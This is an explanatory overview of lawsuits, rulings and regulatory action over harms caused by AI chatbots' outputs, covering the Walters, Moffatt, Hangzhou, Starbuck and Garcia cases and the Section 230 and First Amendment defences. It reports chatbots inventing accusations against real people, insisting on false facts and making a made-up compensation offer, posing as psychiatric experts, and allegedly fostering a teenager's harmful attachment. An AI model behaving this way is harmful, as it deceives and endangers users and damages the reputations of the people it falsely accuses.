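# Legal consequences for AI companies over harms caused by their language models

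## Kinds of legal outcome and the law behind them

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that composes an answer to whatever a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Character.AI offer these models to the public as chatbots. Some also sell them as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running code or using websites. Chatbots have falsely accused real people, and some users have died or hurt others after long conversations with one. Since 2023 the people affected, or their families, have sued the companies, and public authorities have begun to do the same.

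Most of the legal consequences that AI companies had faced by 6 December 2026 were settlements, early rulings that let a case continue, measures by regulators, or lawsuits that no court had yet decided. Few were final findings against a developer, the company that builds a language model or the chatbot made from it. In January 2026, for example, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with several families over teenagers' suicides (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over safety claims that the state considers deceptive (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). Neither the agreement nor the filing of the lawsuit determined whether a company was at fault.

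The harms covered here come from a model's output, meaning the text, image or action it produces in response to a user or a task. A deployer, which is a business that offers someone else's model or chatbot to its own customers, can also be responsible for them. Disputes over the material that companies copied to train their models are a separate subject under copyright law. The books settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, for example, concerned pirated copies, not outputs.

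### What each outcome establishes

| Outcome | What happens | What it establishes about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A person or a public authority starts a lawsuit | Only that someone has made allegations |
| Denied motion to dismiss | A judge refuses the company's request to end the case early | The claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true |
| Summary judgment | A judge decides without a trial, because the evidence leaves no factual dispute that needs one | Which side wins the claim, subject to appeal |
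| Trial verdict | A jury weighs the evidence of both sides | Whether the company is responsible, subject to appeal |
| Settlement | The parties end the claim by agreement | Usually no admission or finding of fault |
| Injunction | A court orders the company to do something or stop doing it | If interim, that the claim justifies protection until the court decides the case; if final, usually that the company broke the law |
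| Regulator's order or fine | A public authority applies a statute | Usually a breach, unless a court overturns the decision |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor formally accuses the company | No guilt; that takes a conviction |

When a court denies a motion to dismiss, it lets the case proceed without deciding whether the alleged facts are true. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements in which its AI tools allegedly linked him to sexual assault, stalking and other misconduct, all of it invented. In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware court must accept properly pleaded facts as true and decide whether the claim could possibly succeed. Federal courts apply a somewhat stricter test, under which the claim must be plausible.

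Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the AI's output on this point while claiming that it habitually produced falsehoods on every other. Adams still accepted the allegation for the purposes of the motion, because rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour. He took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

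Even scholarly accounts sometimes report an early ruling as a finding of liability. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), an article in PNAS, describes a company in an AI hiring case as having been held liable, but the 2024 ruling in that case, *Mobley v. Workday*, only allowed claims to proceed.

Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have exchanged evidence, and can end a case in the company's favour. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a claim over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors. Google cited the decision in the Starbuck case, but Adams found it of little help because the Delaware court had no evidence to consider, whereas the Georgia court had evidence that included expert testimony the plaintiff had not rebutted.

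A verdict is a finding of responsibility, but an appeal can overturn it. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). The case didn't involve language models, but lawyers on both sides of the chatbot suits study it closely. After the trial court let the verdict stand, Meta said it expected to win on appeal, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

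Injunctions can arrive much faster. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. In July 2026, Techdirt reported the decision as a ruling that Google is liable, but a temporary injunction holds only until a fuller decision.

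A public authority can sue a company or issue an order without any finding that the company broke the law. An attorney general's lawsuit starts with a complaint, which contains unproven allegations. An "order" may only demand information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, without making a finding against any of them.

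### The main claims

**Negligence** is failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Much of the evidence concerns what the company's tests revealed, which safeguards it considered, and why it released the product when it did.

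Under **strict product liability**, a seller is liable for an injury caused by a defective product even if it took every precaution. Two kinds of defect matter most for language models. A design defect is a flaw in how the product was conceived, so every unit has it. A failure to warn is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger the maker knew or should have known about. To identify a design defect, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, and others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who took his own life, rely on the customer-expectations test in their suit against OpenAI.

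A plaintiff bringing a product claim must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, calls this unclear because courts have typically seen software as a service. The main authority offered for that view is a 1984 California tax case about programs on punch cards, which is weak support for a rule about injuries. A federal judge has since let product claims over a chatbot go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). If the user has died, relatives usually sue for wrongful death, but they must still prove negligence, a defect or some other underlying wrong.

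**Defamation** law protects reputation. According to Adams, a plaintiff in Delaware must show that a damaging statement about them reached a third person who would understand it as damaging, and that injury resulted. For some kinds of accusation, the plaintiff need not prove specific financial loss. Public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

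That test depends on a state of mind, and with AI output it is not obvious whose state of mind counts. A plaintiff suing an organisation must show that the people responsible for the publication had it. Starbuck therefore stresses two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared. The letters could help to prove knowledge if they identified the falsehoods and reached the people able to stop them. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of the required state of mind, which is a higher standard than most civil cases require.

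**Consumer protection law** prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is generally deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. State laws vary, but an authority can often act without proving that a particular person was harmed, and a company's advertising can matter as much as its model's output. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 after a state agency found chatbot characters presenting themselves as psychiatric experts. California's attorney general also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public.

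### The main defences

Under **Section 230**, which Congress enacted in 1996, no provider of an online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A person defamed in a comment can therefore sue whoever wrote it, but generally not the website. Congress wanted to keep the internet market free of heavy regulation and to let services screen what users post without taking on legal risk. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

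Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". The word "another" makes this protection difficult for AI companies to claim, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A user who posts on a website is the provider of that post, but when a chatbot composes a paragraph, the company must attribute the text to someone else, either the user who wrote the prompt or the people who wrote the model's training text.

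Before courts had begun to rule on whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for their models' output, the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) laid out plausible arguments on both sides. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a case about the housing site Roommates.com, an appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search and email systems it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Other courts have protected search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, and a company can argue that a language model likewise predicts words from what other people have written. That argument looks weak when a model makes up an accusation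 that nobody wrote. It is stronger when a chatbot merely repeats a passage from a web page, so the answer may well differ between two outputs of the same product.

Section 230 also covers tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a system that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond that, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*. His remark from the bench is not legally binding.

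Trial courts have since ruled on Section 230 in related disputes. In March 2026 a federal judge in California held in *Bouck v. Meta* that Section 230 did not cover advertising text that Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write. The same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In an earlier case against X, the same federal court let the platform keep its protection even though it used AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. These rulings are consistent with a distinction between writing content and distributing it, though none of the three cases involved a chatbot's answer to a user.

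Many lawyers expect the defence to fail for chatbots. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content, and Character.AI did not raise it in *Garcia*, according to a policy researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025). An authoritative answer may take time, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company denied this immunity cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because services must now pay for long lawsuits before they can appeal. That cost also gives defendants a reason to settle.

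The **First Amendment** to the US Constitution protects speech against government restriction, including court-awarded damages. A company can argue that a chatbot's output reflects the company's editorial choices, or that users have a right to receive it. Opponents reply that speech needs a speaker who knows what is being said, and Hilbert points out that an engineer who trains a model does not know which words it will produce for a given user. Much depends on whether the protection also belongs to listeners, because their right could apply even if the words had no human author. The defence is also hard to combine with Section 230, which requires that the words be someone else's.

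Plaintiffs try to avoid the First Amendment problem by attacking design choices such as missing age checks. This works less well when a chatbot has encouraged a suicidal user, because the alleged harm then comes from the words themselves. Even where the First Amendment applies, its protection is not absolute. Defamation suits, for example, have long been allowed within First Amendment limits such as the actual malice rule.

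**Lack of causation** is the defence that the company's conduct did not bring about the injury. In negligence cases, California courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In cases of suicide or violence, the user's own decision comes between the model's output and the death, and the parties argue over mental illness, other influences and whether the company could have foreseen the outcome. Brown reports that when the family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, the company told the news agency Reuters that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources. A judge can rarely resolve such arguments from the complaint alone, so they tend to matter most at summary judgment and trial.

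### An invented example: the wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a health chatbot on its website. A software company built the chatbot on a language model it licenses from a large AI laboratory. A customer asks how much of a common painkiller she can safely take in a day. The chatbot gives a figure three times the safe limit, she takes that much, and her liver is damaged.

The pharmacy, as the deployer, chose to offer medical answers to the public, so a court hearing a negligence claim would examine whether it tested the chatbot on questions about doses, warned customers and had a pharmacist check any answers. If it advertised the service as "pharmacist-approved" and no pharmacist was involved, a state attorney general could also sue for deception, even if nobody had taken the wrong dose. The pharmacy might claim immunity under Section 230 by arguing that another company's system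 wrote the answer. This defense would be stronger than the software company's, but weaker if the pharmacy's own instructions to the chatbot had shaped the reply.

Because the software company developed the chatbot, the customer could allege a design defect and propose a safer alternative, such as a chatbot that copies doses from an official drug label and declines to answer when it finds none. She could also claim failure to warn if the company knew that its chatbot invented figures.

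The laboratory is less directly involved in the injury. Hilbert would base its responsibility on the model's general tendencies and known failures, including what the laboratory learned from safety testing. It would bear less responsibility if it had told its business customers not to use the model for dosing, or if the software company had removed its safeguards. Proof would be hard in any case, because no one can trace the wrong number to a particular setting in the model. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and require the company to show that it took adequate care. Current US law has no such general rule.

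The companies would also look at the customer's conduct. She may have ignored the label on the bottle, or got the chatbot to answer after it refused by claiming to be a nurse. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately bypasses them. Most US states reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and many allow no damages once that share passes about half.

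Suppose a jury sets the damages at $200,000 and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the pharmacy, 25 percent to the software company, 5 percent to the laboratory and 20 percent to the customer. Her own share of the fault reduces her award to $160,000. In some states she could collect all of it from any one of the three companies, which would then have to recover the other two companies' shares. Elsewhere the pharmacy would owe only $100,000, the software company $50,000 and the laboratory $10,000.

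One claim of this type is already in court. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He used ChatGPT directly, so there is no pharmacy to share the blame.

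## Final decisions on whether a company must pay

As of 6 December 2026, no publicly reported US judgment had ordered a developer to pay damages for a language model's output. Courts worldwide have decided very few such claims on their merits. OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025, and the developer of a Chinese chatbot won in Hangzhou in December 2025. Air Canada lost in British Columbia in 2024 and had to pay a customer C$812.02, but it was a deployer, and its chatbot may not have run on a language model. A Chinese appeal court ruled against an AI provider in 2026, though it is unclear whether the company had to pay anything.

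### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had supplied, but it produced a summary after further requests. In that summary, according to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), a man named Alan Gottlieb was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl realised within about ninety minutes that the accusation was invented, and he never published it.

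A Georgia court refused to dismiss Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI in January 2024, but Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three grounds for the ruling, each enough to defeat the claim: a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover.

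To decide whether ChatGPT's answer had a defamatory meaning, Cason looked closely at what Riehl knew. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, he knew from experience that it made things up, and he was using a version whose data ended before the lawsuit began. Law professor Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her conclusion that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the statements about Walters without trying to verify them. She held that because Riehl did not in fact believe the statements, they had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law.

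This reasoning depends heavily on who was reading. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, so Riehl had good reason to find the story odd, which an employer looking up a stranger would not have. Goldman observes that if general warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving warnings the same weight as people come to trust AI more.

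By contrast, the Munich court that temporarily barred Google's false summaries of two publishers has already rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The facts were also worse for the company. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* recounts that people who searched for a publisher's name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. Google contested the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

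Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing ChatGPT when it knew the model would produce falsehoods. Cason reasoned that this amounted to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for any mistaken output however much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He also had to prove actual malice because he was a public figure, with an audience he put at 1.2 million for each fifteen-minute segment of his show. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid errors.

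Other courts will probably accept Cason's point that an error alone doesn't prove negligence. Her finding that OpenAI took enough care is harder to apply to other cases, because only OpenAI brought expert evidence. A better-prepared plaintiff might show that a practical safeguard would have stopped the model from accusing a named person without a source. Goldman also sees a difficulty in judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice and smaller developers may struggle to match it. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, so the ruling gives little guidance on a company whose model keeps repeating a falsehood after a warning, as Starbuck alleges in his suit against Google.

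Walters's claim for damages was weak. He conceded under questioning before trial that he had suffered no actual harm, so the court could not presume any. He could not seek punitive damages because he had not made the required request for a retraction. He would also have needed to prove actual malice, because the accusation touched on a matter of public concern.

This ground is hard to dispute, but few plaintiffs will make the same concession. Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees, alleges in a Minnesota lawsuit that it lost customers after an AI platform generated a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists the case among several American claims over chatbot statements.

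AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the result with a hypothetical in which a newspaper prints a chatbot's false accusation. The victim would have little chance of winning a suit against the chatbot's maker but a better chance against the newspaper, which the article considers sound policy. That works when the accusation reaches the public through a journalist, but it does nothing for a person whose customer or employer reads it directly from the chatbot and believes it.

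No public report of an appeal has appeared, and Tedone's review of the case in July 2026 mentions none.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, but Air Canada would not refund the difference, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

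In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but it did not explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other.

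Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

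More general legal principles also support holding the company responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Wherever the law has addressed the question, AI systems are objects, and the law normally attributes an object's effects to a person or company. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada much either, since a business is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

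Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 by his own figures, but two addition errors each lowered them by C$10.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have worked from scripted answers. The decision supports holding a company responsible for what its website tells customers, whatever software produces the words. The case did not raise the question of whether a developer that supplies such software is responsible. It also did not settle whether contract terms can protect the company using the software, because Air Canada never put the terms it relied on in evidence.

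A German appeal court has since applied a similar rule to a company run by two doctors. The chatbot on their website had falsely told consumers that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible regardless of the data behind the chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. A consumer organisation brought the case under unfair competition law and won an injunction against the false claims.

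### The Hangzhou decision

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a Chinese university. The chatbot described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information proved wrong. After Liang showed it admissions information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. This account comes from Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report credited to China's *People's Court Daily*. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* confirms the main facts.

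The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The offer of compensation did not bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make its own promises or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey an offer, and it had given no outward sign that it would honour whatever the model generated. The court added that, given general social attitudes and business practice, Liang could not reasonably rely on a promise the model had produced at random.

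Neither the Hangzhou court nor the British Columbia tribunal treated the chatbot as a person, yet Moffatt won and Liang lost. One reason is that Moffatt's claim was about careless misinformation, so it did not matter whether Air Canada had promised anything. The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to inform customers about its own services, which is much closer to using a machine to convey the company's intentions. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, the result could be different when a shop's chatbot quotes the shop's own prices or refund policy.

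Liang also claimed that the false information itself had caused a loss. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so the court had to decide whether the chatbot was a product. Following China's rules on generative AI, the court classified the chatbot as a service and therefore required Liang to prove fault. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use for which an inspector could set a practical quality standard, that false information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates. The court also thought that strict liability might hold back the industry.

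That last reason is a policy choice, and other countries may choose differently. The point about control is disputable, because strict product liability applies however careful the maker was, and the judge in *Garcia* allowed such claims over a chatbot to proceed.

In the court's view, how much care a provider owes depends on the content and the setting. A provider must strictly screen out material that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interprets this as a duty to achieve a result, so generating such material is itself proof of fault. For ordinary inaccuracies, the provider must warn users prominently and use the technical measures common in its industry. According to lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court expected more from services in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not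 Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, 2026).

The chatbot in Liang's case displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval, which means it looked up documents before answering. The Hangzhou court found that the company had taken reasonable care, and the warnings were part of the evidence for this. Warnings had also helped OpenAI in Georgia, both as evidence of care and because they changed what the chatbot's words meant to the reader.

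Liang's claim would have failed even with proof of carelessness. Liang alleged a missed chance to apply and extra costs for checking the information, but offered no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers ask what a provider would owe if false output led to mental harm or a death, especially among minors or other vulnerable users, a question the Hangzhou court did not have to answer.

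### Rulings against AI companies in 2026

The next important Chinese ruling went against the provider. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld an appeal over AI-generated falsehoods that had harmed a person's reputation, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). The court did not impose strict liability, so its decision is compatible with the Hangzhou ruling. The injury was also different. The Hangzhou court had noted that Liang claimed only financial loss, not a violation of personality rights, which in Chinese law include reputation.

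It is unclear what the Nanjing provider had to do. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, reports that a court ordered Baidu to apologize after its AI feature falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. This may be the same dispute. It is unconfirmed whether money was awarded in either account.

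Two other Chinese companies did have to pay for what their AI service produced. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they had used AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements for posting on a large social media platform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan for its losses and expenses. According to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026), the court found that they had failed to take reasonable care in both the operation and the purpose of the tool. The case shows that a court can award damages for harmful AI output, but because it was an unfair competition case between businesses, it is weak evidence of what an injured individual could recover from the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

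German courts have also ruled against the companies behind AI output. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for a false statement that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), which is also an AI-written summary. The Munich court threatened Google with a fine to enforce its order, but the fine would not compensate the publishers.

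In late October, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) still described a court reckoning for AI companies in the United States as a possibility, and it mentions no award against an AI developer. The Meta penalties it reports help explain why such awards may be slow to come. They include $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, many details of which emerged nearly ten years earlier, and Meta expects to win on appeal. Chatbot cases also end early. For example, Starbuck's 2025 lawsuit against Meta settled after four months.

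### How far these decisions can guide other courts

The *Walters* decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, though judges elsewhere can adopt its reasoning if they find it convincing. It is a weak guide to the legal effect of warnings because it rests on three independent grounds, and OpenAI would have won even if Cason had thought the warnings useless. Tedone expects that a claimant with the same facts would also struggle in England, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only person who read the accusation did not believe it. An English court could reach that result without adopting Cason's view of how users read ChatGPT.

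The tribunal in *Moffatt* has even less formal authority. It is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. A higher court can review its decisions, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates. Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing; the passenger had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. His central point should still apply elsewhere, because it rests on an ordinary rule about businesses and their customers and doesn't depend on a theory of AI.

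Chinese courts don't have to follow the Hangzhou ruling as common-law courts follow higher courts, although Sixth Tone describes it as a precedent. Formal guidance comes mainly from cases that the Supreme People's Court selects. The full judgment was not public in February 2026, which made it hard for outsiders to examine the evidence of the provider's care. The court classified chatbots as services partly because of Chinese regulations, so a foreign court is more likely to borrow its account of what a careful provider does than its refusal to apply product law.

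*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general legal principles, developed by judges case by case, handle new technology better than special statutes do. Courts in the United States have barely begun to develop those principles for language models. Appeal courts will need to rule on cases where a reader believed a model's false statement and someone suffered a provable loss.

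## Early court rulings on whether claims can proceed

Few claims over language models have reached a final decision, so most of the law on them comes from early rulings. In the two most important U.S. rulings, judges let lawsuits proceed. Judge Anne Conway did so in May 2025 in a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's death, and Judge Meghan Adams did so in July 2026 in Robert Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so neither found that a company had done anything wrong.

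### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, lets users chat with characters, some based on fictional people. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Within a couple of months, Sewell was addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He left his basketball team, and his schoolwork declined. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

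The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' words were speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that a company may assert its users' rights. She compared Character Technologies to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on selling beer to young men.

Conway was less convinced that the output was speech. The defendants pointed out that courts protect video games and social media, but Conway asked how a chatbot resembles them. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output raised a similar doubt,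 and she declined to classify it as speech so early in the case.

She therefore left the question open, and the company could raise it again at summary judgment. MLex took her to mean that Character.AI must prove with evidence that a chatbot's words are protected.

Free speech advocates objected even to this. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, says that words strung together are plainly speech, and thinks a court can only ask who the speaker is. He also faults the defence strategy. By relying on the listeners' rights, the companies avoided admitting that they publish the chatbot's words, which could hurt them in a defamation case. But they gave up a stronger argument, their own right to publish, and had to defend the rights of a listener whom the product had allegedly harmed. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. *The Disintegration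 of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and treats this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

Goldman is probably right about the word "speech", but that would not have ended the case. A court that accepted chatbot output as speech would still have to decide how much the First Amendment protects that output when the listener is a child in distress.

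FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to such an appeal after losing a motion to dismiss. The parties later settled, so the question remains open.

#### In what sense the app was a product

Strict liability in Florida requires a defective "product". The legal guide that Florida courts follow does not define the word and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She relied on a Florida case against Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court accepted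 the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not ideas expressed in it.

Conway applied the same test. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. She also objected that characters were designed with human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm", stuttering to seem nervous and displaying an ellipsis as if they were typing. Her complaint also covered content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that these conversations could have harmed Sewell only because of the alleged design defects.

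Conway treated one app as a product under Florida law, and only for claims about its design. She did not rule out that its output was speech. Many accounts leave out these limits. One article is headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, a law firm page, reports that the app is a product, and even Hilbert describes the decision as treating an entire chatbot as one. Other judges are free to disagree with Conway, and the maker of a different chatbot could point to different features.

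#### How Google stayed in the case

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let Garcia proceed against it on two theories.

One of Garcia's arguments for holding Google liable was that it had supplied a component of Character.AI's app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped to build it into a product and this made the product defective. Google would not have been a supplier merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, Google's earlier language model, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", where both founders had worked, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing hardware.

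The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and its own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. On substantial help, she distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court decision that cleared Twitter of aiding terrorists who had used its service like everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

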